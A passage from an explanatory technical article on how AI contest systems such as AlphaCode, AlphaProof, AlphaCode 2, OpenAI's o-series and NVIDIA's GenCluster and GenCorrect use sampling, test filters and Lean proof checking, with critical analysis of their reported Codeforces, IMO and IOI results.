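|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples, no filter | 9.65% | 0.51% | 0.09% |
| Five chosen from 1,000 by the filter | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
| All 1,000 submitted | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

The filter multiplied the solve rate by 2.5 on the introductory problems and by 34 on the competition problems. It also came close to perfect selection, which is easier with 1,000 samples than with a million because there are fewer false positives. However, the hidden tests in APPS are weak, so a wrong program that passes the example tests has a good chance of passing the hidden tests too.

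Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, points out in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022) that AlphaCode depends completely on the example tests. He estimates that without them its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, while human contestants would usually manage with a little more work. For Codex with a single submission, the success rate without the tests fell by a factor of about 150 on the competition problems (from 3.04% to 0.02%) but only 5.5 on the introductory ones. His estimate therefore seems reasonable for hard problems and far too high for easy ones. In either case, his main point stands. Much of AlphaCode's success comes from example tests, which contests supply and many programming tasks do not.

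Davis also expects the number of samples needed to grow exponentially with program length. He suggests that if 20 lines take a million samples, 200 lines might take 10^60. That is a million raised to the tenth power, as if ten 20-line pieces all had to be right in the same sample. He presents this as a guess that needs testing. The million is a rough figure, because AlphaCode solved more than half as many test problems with 1,000 samples as with 100,000, so many 20-line programs needed far fewer than a million. The guess also assumes the model stays the same. A better model is more likely to get each piece right, and over ten pieces that improvement is raised to the tenth power too.

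*Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) describes a later system and reports better results than AlphaCode's on CodeContests, with far fewer model calls. This is some evidence that sampling can make up for a weak model but isn't the only way to solve these problems. The two systems use different models and different procedures, so the comparison can't show which of these improved the results.

Most of what is known about AlphaCode's components comes from its developers. Only they could remove one part at a time while keeping the data, model and number of samples the same, and they report disappointing results as well as good ones. But they tuned the clustering settings on the same validation problems they used to measure its benefit. At 100,000 samples, clustering added 3.6 points for the 41B model on the validation set and 1.9 points on the test set. The test gain is about three problems,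 from a single trained model. The developers added the five changes to training and prompts one after another, so the gain credited to each depends on the changes already made. Their comparison of selection methods leaves out a learned scorer, although they had trained one. It therefore supports using the example tests over choosing at random, but doesn't show whether a scorer would have been better than clustering at picking among the programs that passed those tests.

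Outsiders could not easily check the full system either. DeepMind released the dataset but, according to *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, not the code to reproduce the generation and evaluation from start to finish. The CodeT experiment tested only the clustering step, on much easier tasks and with 100 samples per task.

### Ten Codeforces contests

The developers also tested AlphaCode on Codeforces, which has stronger hidden tests and human contestants for comparison. They used all ten contests from December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They pooled samples from the 41B and 9B models, a combination that had done best on the validation set but later turned out to be no better than the 41B model alone on the test set.

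Li and colleagues submitted the programs after the contests had ended and calculated where AlphaCode would have placed. They simulated 7,500 TPU chips running throughout each contest. In a two-hour contest, AlphaCode would choose its first submission by minute 12, five more by minute 60 and the last four by minute 108, or sooner if enough samples had passed the example tests. They repeated the procedure twice, using the same samples in a different order and new inputs for clustering.

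On average, 54.3% of contestants did better than AlphaCode. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) describes this as about the level of the median competitor, and quotes Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, as comparing AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor". Its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. That is a better standing than its average rank in the contests, probably because stronger users enter more often. AlphaCode made an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved, so its first or second choice was often right.

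A median rank did not require solving hard problems. Over the three runs, including attempts beyond the tenth, AlphaCode solved 23 different problems, 16 of them rated 1000 or lower. It solved one problem rated 1800, but only after 91 wrong submissions. The hardest problem it solved within the ten-submission limit was rated 1700.

In the second and third runs, the developers also let AlphaCode continue past ten submissions, which Codeforces permits with penalties. This improved its average rank in those runs by only about 2.5 points, from roughly 51% to 48.8%, with an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem. Comparing 48.8% with 54.3% exaggerates the improvement, because the 54.3% includes the first run, which was the worst of the three and had no unlimited version. AlphaCode solved 42 problems in the two runs instead of 35, but the seven extra solutions came after 1,118 wrong submissions,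 including 359 on one problem rated 900. AlphaCode had written a correct program for each of these seven problems, but its selection method had failed to put it in the first ten submissions.

The ranks also varied greatly with the order of the samples. The average ranks for the three runs were 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%. In one contest, AlphaCode solved only the easiest problem in all three runs. Just under half of the contestants did better when it solved that problem on its first submission, two or three minutes into the contest, but 91% did better when it made four wrong submissions first and took ten minutes.

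Two features of the simulation helped AlphaCode. For problems with several valid answers, the developers replaced the printed example output with the one that most human solutions gave, which no contestant could have known during the contest. Otherwise, the filter would have rejected correct programs whose valid answers differed from the printed one. The change affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved. The result also depended on how quickly AlphaCode submitted, and the simulation gave it 7,500 chips. AlphaCode would have finished behind 48.4% of contestants if its correct submissions had all come instantly, and behind 77.2% if they had all come at the last possible moment.

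## AlphaProof: searching for proofs that Lean accepts

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, uses Lean to check every step of a proof and trains its model on the proofs that Lean accepts. AlphaCode, by contrast, runs its filter only on finished programs and does not use the results to update its model. AlphaProof's design follows AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The moves in AlphaProof are Lean tactics, and the game ends when no goals remain to be proved or the computing budget runs out.

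### Verdicts on tactics, subgoals and finished proofs

An attempt begins with a formal statement. Lean prints the proof state as text, AlphaProof's model reads it and writes a tactic, and the harness runs the tactic in Lean. Hubert and colleagues count a tactic as successful only if it runs without an error and produces a piece of proof term that type-checks and contains no `sorry`. The search discards all other tactics, so it never builds on an invalid step.

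Lean's check of a single tactic rules out errors of logic, but it doesn't show that the tactic brings the proof closer to completion. For example, if the goal is "p or q" and only q is true, the tactic `left` replaces the goal with p, which can't be proved. Lean still accepts the tactic, because a proof of p would be enough to prove "p or q".

When a tactic splits a goal such as "p and q" into independent parts, the harness creates a separate proof state for each part. Once Lean reports that no goals remain in one of these states, AlphaProof has proved that part and can keep the proof, even if it fails to prove the others.

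Checking subgoals separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a theorem splits into two subgoals and the model has a 1% chance of proving each in one attempt. If it has to write the whole proof at once, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average. If Lean checks the subgoals separately, the model needs about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in all.

A final check of the finished proof is necessary because the harness takes shortcuts during the search. While AlphaProof works on one subgoal, the harness fills in the others with a private axiom that, like `sorry`, can prove anything. Another private axiom turns a goal into its negation, so that AlphaProof can try to disprove a statement. A proof that relied on either axiom would be worthless. The harness therefore writes every completed proof or disproof to a file, along with the full theorem, and runs the standard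 version of Lean on it. The kernel checks the whole proof again, and a separate command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

A false positive would do more harm in AlphaProof than in AlphaCode, where it wastes at most a submission. AlphaProof trains on the proofs that pass, so if the harness accepted an invalid trick, training would make the model use it more often.

### How the search chooses tactics

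AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It proposes tactics for a proof state, six at a time, and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. The estimate comes from the training reward, which is −1 for every tactic. A state's value is the sum of the rewards still to come, so a state ten tactics from a finished proof has a value of −10.

When a state has several subgoals, Hubert and colleagues set its value to minus the number of tactics needed for the hardest one, rather than minus the total for all of them. If two subgoals need three and ten tactics, the state's value is −10 rather than −13. They chose this rule because it encourages AlphaProof to split goals evenly. A split into subgoals that need five tactics each has a higher value (−5) than a split into subgoals that need nine and one (−9), although both total ten.

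The search builds a tree with the theorem at its root. A tactic leads from one proof state to the next. At most states any one successful tactic is enough (an OR node), but where a goal has split, AlphaProof has to prove all the subgoals (an AND node). Each round of the search, called a simulation, has three stages:

1. Starting from the root, the search repeatedly follows the tactic with the highest score until it reaches a state that it has not explored.
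2. The network proposes tactics for this state and estimates its value. Lean rejects the invalid tactics, and the search merges those that lead to the same state.
3. The search passes the new estimate back up the path and updates the values of the states on it.

The score of a tactic is

Q + c × π^(1/τ) × √N / (n + 1)

where N is the number of times the search has followed any tactic from this state and n is the number of times it has followed this one. Q measures how promising the tactic looks. If the estimate is that T tactics remain, Q is 0.99^(T − 1), which gives 1 for one tactic, 0.91 for ten and 0.37 for 100. The other term favors tactics that the search has seldom tried. Its multiplier c grows with the number of visits, from about 0.004 after ten to 0.8 after 4,000, so the search follows its estimates closely at first and spreads out later.

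The symbol π is the probability that the network gives to the tactic. With τ = 200, the setting in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, π has almost no effect. A tactic with a probability of 0.001 still gets 97% of the weight of a tactic with a probability of 1. The network therefore guides the search mainly through the tactics it proposes and the values it estimates, and hardly at all through how it ranks those tactics.

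At an AND node, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, which directs it to the subgoal that looks hardest. AlphaProof must prove every subgoal, so if the hardest one can't be proved, time spent on the others is wasted.

A tactic can be any text that Lean can parse, so the options at a state aren't limited in number like the legal moves in a chess position. The network therefore proposes six more tactics at states that the search visits often. With the published settings, this first happens after about 2,150 visits to a state. Even the root has only 12 proposed tactics after 4,000 simulations, so the search is narrow and depends heavily on the quality of the network's first few suggestions.

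AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt because it has no opponent and can return to any earlier state, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move before its opponent replies. The search stops when AlphaProof finds a proof or a disproof, or when it has used up its simulations.

AlphaProof's value estimates are learned and sometimes wrong. A wrong estimate can make AlphaProof waste search time on a hopeless branch or neglect a good one, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false proof. This is an advantage over systems that use a learned scorer to pick their final answer.

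### Training on 80 million formal statements

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib. It could then imitate Lean proofs, but to improve by trial and error it needed many theorems to attempt. Because people have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, to translate problems into Lean. It produced around 80 million formal statements from about a million problems, because the developers kept several translations of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved. This took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's chips running for a day), compared with about 80,000 for the main training that followed.

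In the main training, a program called the matchmaker picks a formal statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it, with equal probability. If the search succeeds, the states and tactics along the successful path become training data. The network learns to propose those tactics and to estimate how many steps were left. Failed attempts add nothing to the training data.

The matchmaker gives most attempts to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, a statement still unsolved after eight attempts gets a tenth of the normal weight, and one that AlphaProof has proved 12 times in a row gets a thousandth. AlphaProof never returns to a statement it has disproved. The budget for an attempt starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% for each recent failure on the same statement, up to 16,000. These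 rules favor problems of intermediate difficulty, as Bae's calculations do.

Many of the 80 million statements are mistranslations, but AlphaProof can still train on them. Suppose the original problem is to prove that x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive number x. If the translator leaves out the word "positive", the statement is false, since x = −1 gives −2. AlphaProof can practice finding counterexamples by disproving it with this value. If the translator writes 1 in place of 2, the statement is true but weaker than the original. A proof of it is still valid, and some of the same tactics may work on the original. In both cases Lean's result is correct for the statement as written, which is enough for training.

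With a target problem, the same mistakes can lead AlphaProof to spend days reaching a correct but useless verdict. Disproving the first statement would leave the original question open, and proving the second would not establish the desired bound of 2.

Hubert and colleagues measured the translator's accuracy on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, and 50 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A panel of about three Lean experts judged one translation of each problem. The translator correctly translated 60% of the IMO problems and 64% of the Putnam problems. Its accuracy on the IMO problems was 81.3% in algebra and 76.9% in number theory, but only 33.3% in combinatorics. With 50 problems in each set, the margin of error for each overall score is about 14 points either way.

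These figures describe translations that had already been filtered. The translator produced several versions, and a harness narrowed them down with a syntax check, a majority vote, a test of whether the meaning survived translation in both directions, and quick attempts by AlphaProof to prove or disprove each version. A single unfiltered translation is probably less accurate. But IMO and Putnam problems are harder than many of the million training problems, so the training set's accuracy could be higher or lower than 60%.

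The developers also used Lean to train the translation model. Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model wrote new translations of problems that already had a correct one, and a quick version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the two were equivalent. When it succeeded, the developers added the new translation and the model's written reasoning to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

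This filter checks logical equivalence exactly, but logically equivalent statements can differ in meaning. Any two provable statements are logically equivalent. The versions of the example with 2 and with 1 are both true, so proving each one shows that they are equivalent. A wrong translation can therefore pass if AlphaProof can quickly prove both it and the correct one. Limiting the computing budget reduces this risk for hard problems but not for easy ones.

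During the main training, AlphaProof proved or disproved a growing share of its training statements and improved on contest problems that were not in the training data. The finished network solved about 30% of a collection of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, a level earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. In repeated-sampling terms, training on Lean's verdicts raised each attempt's chance of success, so AlphaProof needed fewer attempts.

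### Training on one hard problem

DeepMind can also apply the training loop to a single problem that AlphaProof has failed to solve, a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). First, a Gemini model, shown examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants, writes variants of the problem, including simpler versions, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Another program creates more variants by systematically changing the hypotheses and the goal. For the problem about x + 1/x, a useful variant might be the lemma that x² + 1 is at least 2x, since dividing by x then gives the result.

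Lean checks that each variant is correctly written, and the most promising ones become starting points for new variants, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants of one problem. AlphaProof then copies its network and trains the copy on the target and its variants, using the same loop of proof attempts, disproof attempts and updates. It stops once it proves the target.

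The variants can be false, trivial or irrelevant, for the same reason that mistranslations can be used in training. Only the target has to be a correct translation of the original problem. Ordinary sampling doesn't change the chance that each attempt succeeds, but TTRL is meant to raise it. If practice on variants raised the chance from 0.00001 to 0.001, AlphaProof would need a hundredth as many attempts on average.

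Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of problems that experts had written in Lean. The formal-imo set contains 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and PutnamBench-test contains 189 Putnam problems from even-numbered years since 1990. The table shows the share of problems that AlphaProof solved. The "all" column for formal-imo combines its three subjects.

| Computing per problem | Method | formal-imo, all | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | PutnamBench-test |
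|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | TTRL | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | TTRL | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

Even at its lowest compute setting, AlphaProof solved far more of the same Putnam problems than earlier systems had. The best competing system in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 2025, had solved 5.3%. AlphaProof also solved 99.6% of the test problems in miniF2F, which is older and easier, after DeepMind had corrected errors in the benchmark's formal statements.

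More computing steadily improves the results, but each gain requires a large increase. Going from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a 360-fold increase, adds 10.5 points on formal-imo and 11.5 on PutnamBench-test, or a little over four points for each tenfold increase. The highest setting uses 500 TPU-days per problem, or 129,000 TPU-days for all of formal-imo, which is more than the main training took. At that setting, AlphaProof solved about 38 more problems than with the 12-hour search.

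Hubert and colleagues credit TTRL with solving problems that more search alone could not. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every TTRL result uses at least 100 times as much computing as the longest search. If plain search had kept gaining at the same rate per tenfold increase in computing, it would have reached about 56% on formal-imo and 53% on PutnamBench-test at 500 TPU-days, two or three points below TTRL. It might well have leveled off long before then, since search cannot find a proof if the network never proposes one of the necessary tactics. A comparison with equal computing is needed to determine how much of the gain comes from the training.

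AlphaProof is weakest at combinatorics, where 500 TPU-days per problem raised the solve rate only to 20.3%. The translator was also weakest at combinatorics, and people find these problems difficult to write in Lean too. AlphaProof therefore probably had fewer faithfully translated combinatorics problems to train on, although the subject may just be harder for it.

To keep the test problems out of the training data, the developers excluded all Lean code from the first stage of training and, before translation, removed any document that closely resembled a benchmark problem. But the web text in the first stage may have included ordinary-language solutions to past IMO and Putnam problems, which could have helped.

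The formal statements in the benchmark are themselves translations. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* describes them as a mix of Google's own work and adaptations from miniF2F and a Mathlib archive. It also warns that the English copies of the problems often contradict one another.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

Testing on a new contest avoids the risk that the model has already seen the solutions. DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the IMO problems of July 2024 came out. The contest has six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof attempted five. Mathlib lacked many of the definitions needed for P4, the geometry problem, so a separate system called AlphaGeometry 2 attempted it.

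Lean experts wrote the five formal statements by hand. The judges had agreed to this, since they were mainly interested in whether the system could solve the problems once they were in Lean. P6, the hardest problem of the contest, shows what such a translation involves. As Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives it, the problem defines a function f on the rational numbers as "aquaesulian" if, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

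f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to show that some integer c limits how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take, whichever aquaesulian function one chooses, and to find the smallest such c. The answer is 2. If `values f` stands for the set of these values, the main part of the Lean statement is, in simplified form:

```
IsLeast {c | ∀ f, IsAquaesulian f →
  (values f).Finite ∧ (values f).ncard ≤ c} 2
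```

This means that 2 is the least number in the set of all c that work. `ncard` counts the elements of a set, but Mathlib defines it as 0 for infinite sets. Without the `Finite` condition, a function with infinitely many values would count as having none, and a proof would not have to rule it out. A translator who overlooked this convention would have given AlphaProof a weaker theorem to prove, and the kernel would have accepted a proof of it.

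*IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a guide to translating these problems, warns that mistakes are likely in any formal statement that nobody has tested by writing a formal solution. The experts translating the 2024 problems had just received them. Their first attempts at P5, a combinatorics problem, failed, and after a day they still had no correct statement of it.

DeepMind also ran its automatic translator as a side experiment, and it correctly translated P1, P2 and P6, the three problems that AlphaProof solved. A fully automatic system might therefore have achieved the same score, but it would have needed a way to identify which of its translations were right.

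#### Refuting wrong answers

Four of the five problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof had to find the answer itself. Wieser (2024), a member of the AlphaProof team, confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users, that the formal statements left a blank for the answer. Wieser added that the harness prevented AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that would change the type of the equation.

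Leaving a blank for the answer creates another loophole. P1 asks for the set of all real numbers with a certain property. If someone filled in "the set of all real numbers with that property", the kernel would accept the resulting theorem, because every set equals itself. People therefore have to decide whether an answer is in an acceptable form.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, proposed 500 answers to each problem. DeepMind tuned this step to include the right answer among the 500, even if many others were wrong, and it did so for all four problems. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers to P1, 98% of those to P2 and 7% of those to P6. If nearly all 500 candidates were wrong, about five wrong answers would have remained for P1, ten for P2 and 465 for P6.

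The difference probably comes from what a refutation requires. P1 is to find every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for all positive integers n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The correct answer is the even integers. If Gemini proposes all integers, a short calculation refutes it, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

Wrong answers to P6 are harder to refute. To refute the answer 5, AlphaProof has to show that a smaller limit also works, which means proving something about every aquaesulian function. To refute the answer 1, it has to construct an aquaesulian function for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two different values. Each of these is a large part of a full solution, so refutation did little to narrow down the answers and left most of the work to the later proof attempts.

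As long as the formal statement is right, a refutation never removes the correct answer, because a correct answer has no valid disproof. Unlike AlphaCode's example tests, this filter therefore has no false negatives. Wrong answers that survive it (false positives) use computing time, but they don't make the final result wrong, because AlphaProof can't prove them later either.

#### Three proofs and a score

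After refuting what it could, AlphaProof used TTRL on the full problems. It proved P1, P2 and P6, taking two to three days for each, but did not solve the two combinatorics problems, P3 and P5. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4 within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version. This was less surprising because *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

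The kernel had accepted the three Lean proofs, but DeepMind also asked two mathematicians to mark the solutions by the contest's rules. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave all four solutions full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, in the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. Of the 609 contestants, 58 reached gold and only five solved P6.

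The system did not earn its silver-medal score under contest conditions. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours and do not translate problems into Lean. In the discussion that Wieser started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard objected that students would also have solved far more problems given three days. He still considered the result a large advance over earlier systems, which could typically solve only a few of the easiest IMO problems.

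A year later DeepMind dropped the translation step. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a Gemini model working entirely in ordinary language earned a gold-medal score of 35 points. This approach removes the risk of misformalization, but it produces no formal proofs for a kernel to check, so human graders had to judge the proofs.

The AlphaProof solutions are valid but strange. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who uses Lean, noted in the same discussion that the P2 proof begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The entire substantive argument is in the base case, and the remaining case follows immediately from its own hypothesis. Other lines contain symbols that have no effect. Lean experts had to add comments before publication to make the proofs easier to follow.

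AlphaProof's reward favors proofs with fewer tactics, but a single tactic can be a long and tangled line, and a pointless step lowers the reward by only one point. The kernel checks that each step is justified but not that it is needed, so nothing in the training encouraged AlphaProof to write proofs that people can read.

AlphaProof may also find a solution in one run and miss it in another. Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, notes that the proofs in the *Nature* paper are essentially those from 2024, but a participant in the discussion noticed that one of the paper's charts marks P2 of 2024 as unsolved. DeepMind used a different version of AlphaProof for the contest than for the benchmarks, which may explain the mismatch. The solve rate depends on the version and the run, although any proof that Lean has accepted remains valid.

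## Contest systems since AlphaCode and AlphaProof

A model that writes correct programs more often than AlphaCode's did should need fewer candidates and gain less from a filter. Contest results since 2023 are one way to check this, but the companies with the best results often don't disclose how many candidates their systems generated.

### Fewer samples from better models

AlphaCode 2, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaCode, kept most of the pipeline and replaced the models. The *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a family of models, fine-tuned from Gemini Pro, that write up to a million C++ programs per problem. Filtering, mainly on the example tests, removes about 95% of them and leaves about 50,000. AlphaCode 2 then clusters these, and a learned scorer selects one program to submit from each of the ten largest clusters.

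On 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% within ten submissions, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. It needed about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's performance with a million. On average, 5% of programs pass the filter, so about five of 100 would remain, and AlphaCode 2 could submit them all with little need for clustering or scoring.

AlphaCode 2's solve rate still rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Google DeepMind called the system too costly to run at scale and acknowledged that it relied heavily on filtering out bad programs. AlphaCode 2 ranked above 85% of contestants on its own and above 90% when people specified additional properties for the filter to check, so a better specification still improved results even with a much better model.

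OpenAI then tested whether a stronger model could do without hand-built selection. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares two of the company's reasoning models, o1-ioi and o3. Reasoning models learn by trial and error to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

The comparison uses the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has several subtasks with different limits on the input, and a contestant's score on each subtask is the best from any of their submissions. Contestants may make 50 submissions per problem and see the score for each, so they can use the hidden tests as a filter.

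OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the live contest with a selection procedure much like AlphaCode's. The developers gave the model each subtask separately and sampled 10,000 candidate programs (per subtask in one part of the paper, per problem in another). The model also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and other programs, called validators, to check whether an input obeyed the problem's rules. The harness kept 256 inputs per subtask that each passed at least three quarters of the validators, and grouped the candidates by their outputs on these inputs. It ranked the groups using a learned scorer and penalties for failed tests, then submitted programs from the top-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

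With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 random candidates per problem would have scored 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The selection procedure therefore gained 57 points over random choice, a little over a quarter of the 206 points gained by allowing 10,000 submissions.

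OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems after the contest. The model generated 1,024 candidate programs per problem, without splitting the problem into subtasks or clustering the programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 for which o3 had used the most computation. The submissions scored 396, well above the gold threshold.

El-Kishky and colleagues conclude that o3 did not need the hand-built pipeline because it had learned to check its work in training. Their experiment shows only that a better model more than made up for the lack of a pipeline, while still drawing a thousand candidates and having 50 chances per problem. They changed the model and the selection rule together, and they do not report o3's score with clustering or random choice, so the pipeline might have raised o3's score too.

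Simulated Codeforces contests separate the contributions of the model, the filter and the selection procedure more clearly. On its own, o1-ioi had an estimated rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public example tests raised this to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. Most of the gain came from the simple filter, even though OpenAI had trained o1-ioi to run and correct its own programs. An early version of o3 reached 2724, which is 510 points higher, while the filter and selection procedure together had added 407 points to o1-ioi.

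A model can do some of the filtering itself, as o3 does. When a problem's answers are hard to check, o3 often writes a fast program to submit and a simple, slow one that tries every possibility. It runs both on small random inputs and looks for differences in their output. For Backspace, the slow program could be the one that tries every set of presses. If the fast program used the wrong rule, answering YES exactly when s ends in t, the two would disagree on s = "abc" and t = "a", a case that the example test misses.

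The slow program can supply expected outputs for any number of tests, so nobody has to write them. But it also serves as the specification, and the same model wrote it. If the model has misread the problem, both programs may contain the same mistake and agree on every input.

### Heavy sampling at the IOI in 2025 and 2026

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) returned to heavy sampling to get more out of a weaker model. It used gpt-oss-120b, which is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The method, GenCluster, drew 5,000 candidate programs for each of the 39 subtasks at IOI 2025, or 195,000 in all. It clustered them by their outputs on 100 generated inputs, using validators in the same way as OpenAI.

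GenCluster then ranked the clusters in a tournament, using the program with the longest written reasoning to represent each cluster. Each program played about ten matches against programs from randomly chosen clusters. In each match, gpt-oss-120b read both programs, scored each from 0 to 10 and chose a winner. GenCluster submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taken from the clusters with the most wins. The table shows the scores for several selection rules applied to the same pool of 5,000 candidates per subtask.

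| Selection rule | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random programs | 300 |
| Programs with the longest reasoning | 277 |
| Largest clusters first | 300 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with the other programs | 314 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoned program representing each cluster, ranked by average score | 441 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoned program representing each cluster, ranked by wins | 447 |

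Only the two tournaments that used the programs with the longest reasoning reached the gold threshold of 438. Submitting from the largest cluster first, the rule that worked best for AlphaCode, did no better than random choice. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, since the largest clusters are unlikely to be right when a model rarely writes a correct program. AlphaCode also clustered only programs that had passed the example tests. GenCluster, as published, removes programs that don't compile or that produce no output, but it doesn't check outputs against the examples.

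Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning did worse than choosing at random, although OpenAI had used a similar rule successfully with o3. The difference suggests that o3's gold-level score owed more to the model than to the rule. (Most of these scores probably come from a single run, so gaps of 20 points may be due to chance.)

The tournament added about 150 points to the score for the largest-cluster rule, but it relies on a model to compare two programs, so it isn't an exact checker. Samadi and colleagues warn that style or length may bias the comparison. The tournament also used about 7.3 billion tokens (short pieces of text), as many as generating the candidates did.

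GenCluster's score rose from 332 with 50 candidates per subtask to 447 with 5,000. The gap between its score and what it would have scored with unlimited submissions also widened over that range, as it did for AlphaCode. OpenAI reported a score of 533 at the same contest, which would have placed sixth, but it has not disclosed its method or how much computing it used.

#### Using the contest's own verdicts

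For IOI 2026, NVIDIA built a system that feeds the results of earlier submissions back to the model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) calls the method GenCorrect. The model writes 200 programs for a problem. The harness submits ten that differ as much as possible from one another, and the judge returns a score for each subtask. The model's next prompt includes these scores and three of the earlier programs. The process runs for five rounds, which uses up the 50 submissions.

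The method was developed on the IOI 2025 problems with Ultra-CC, a model with 550 billion parameters. A single program per problem scored 304 points on average. Choosing ten from the first 200 scored 344, and after five rounds the score was 502. Submitting every one of 200 independent candidates, with no limit on submissions, would have scored 505. The hidden tests did much of the filtering, and their detailed verdicts appear to matter. On the problems from the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the judge returns only pass or fail, the same model solved an average of 9.0 problems after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving.

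In the live contest, the system could generate up to 1,800 programs per problem, 200 in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last. It chose ten of the final 1,000 by running them on 100 generated inputs and ranking them with a scoring program the model had written for the problem. The developers used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips.

The developers also chose to run a faster but less accurate version of their model. Storing its numbers at lower precision, along with other changes for speed, made it generate text 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. They judged that generating more candidates would improve their result more than generating better ones. This remains untested because they don't report what the slower version would have scored in the contest, but the choice shows how much they expected sampling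 to matter even with a strong model.

Ultra-CC scored 535 points. The gold threshold was 361, and the best human contestant scored 498, which 24 Chasa's *Китай спечели 3 златни и 1 сребърен медал на олимпиадата по информатика* (2026) also reports. Ficek and colleagues followed the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, so the score is NVIDIA's own claim. Five later runs without the special final round averaged 522 points and ranged from 495 to 546. The lowest-scoring run would have finished behind the best human. The live score fell within that range, so the final round's extra thousand candidates may not have helped.

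Single-program results show how much a better model can replace sampling. When Ficek and colleagues ran open-weight models on the IOI 2025 problems, one program per problem from gpt-oss-120b scored about 244 points on average. GenCluster had raised that model's score to 447 through sampling and selection. GLM-5.2, a newer model, scored about 396 with one program per problem, which is three quarters of that gain. The true gain from the newer model may be smaller, because the problems were already public when its developers trained it.

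### ICPC 2025 and AtCoder 2026

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best university team solved 11. The system's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and it needed nine submissions for the hardest. This is the best contest evidence that a strong model can solve problems with very little help from a judge. AlphaCode had averaged 2.4 submissions on the problems it solved, even though most of them were easy.

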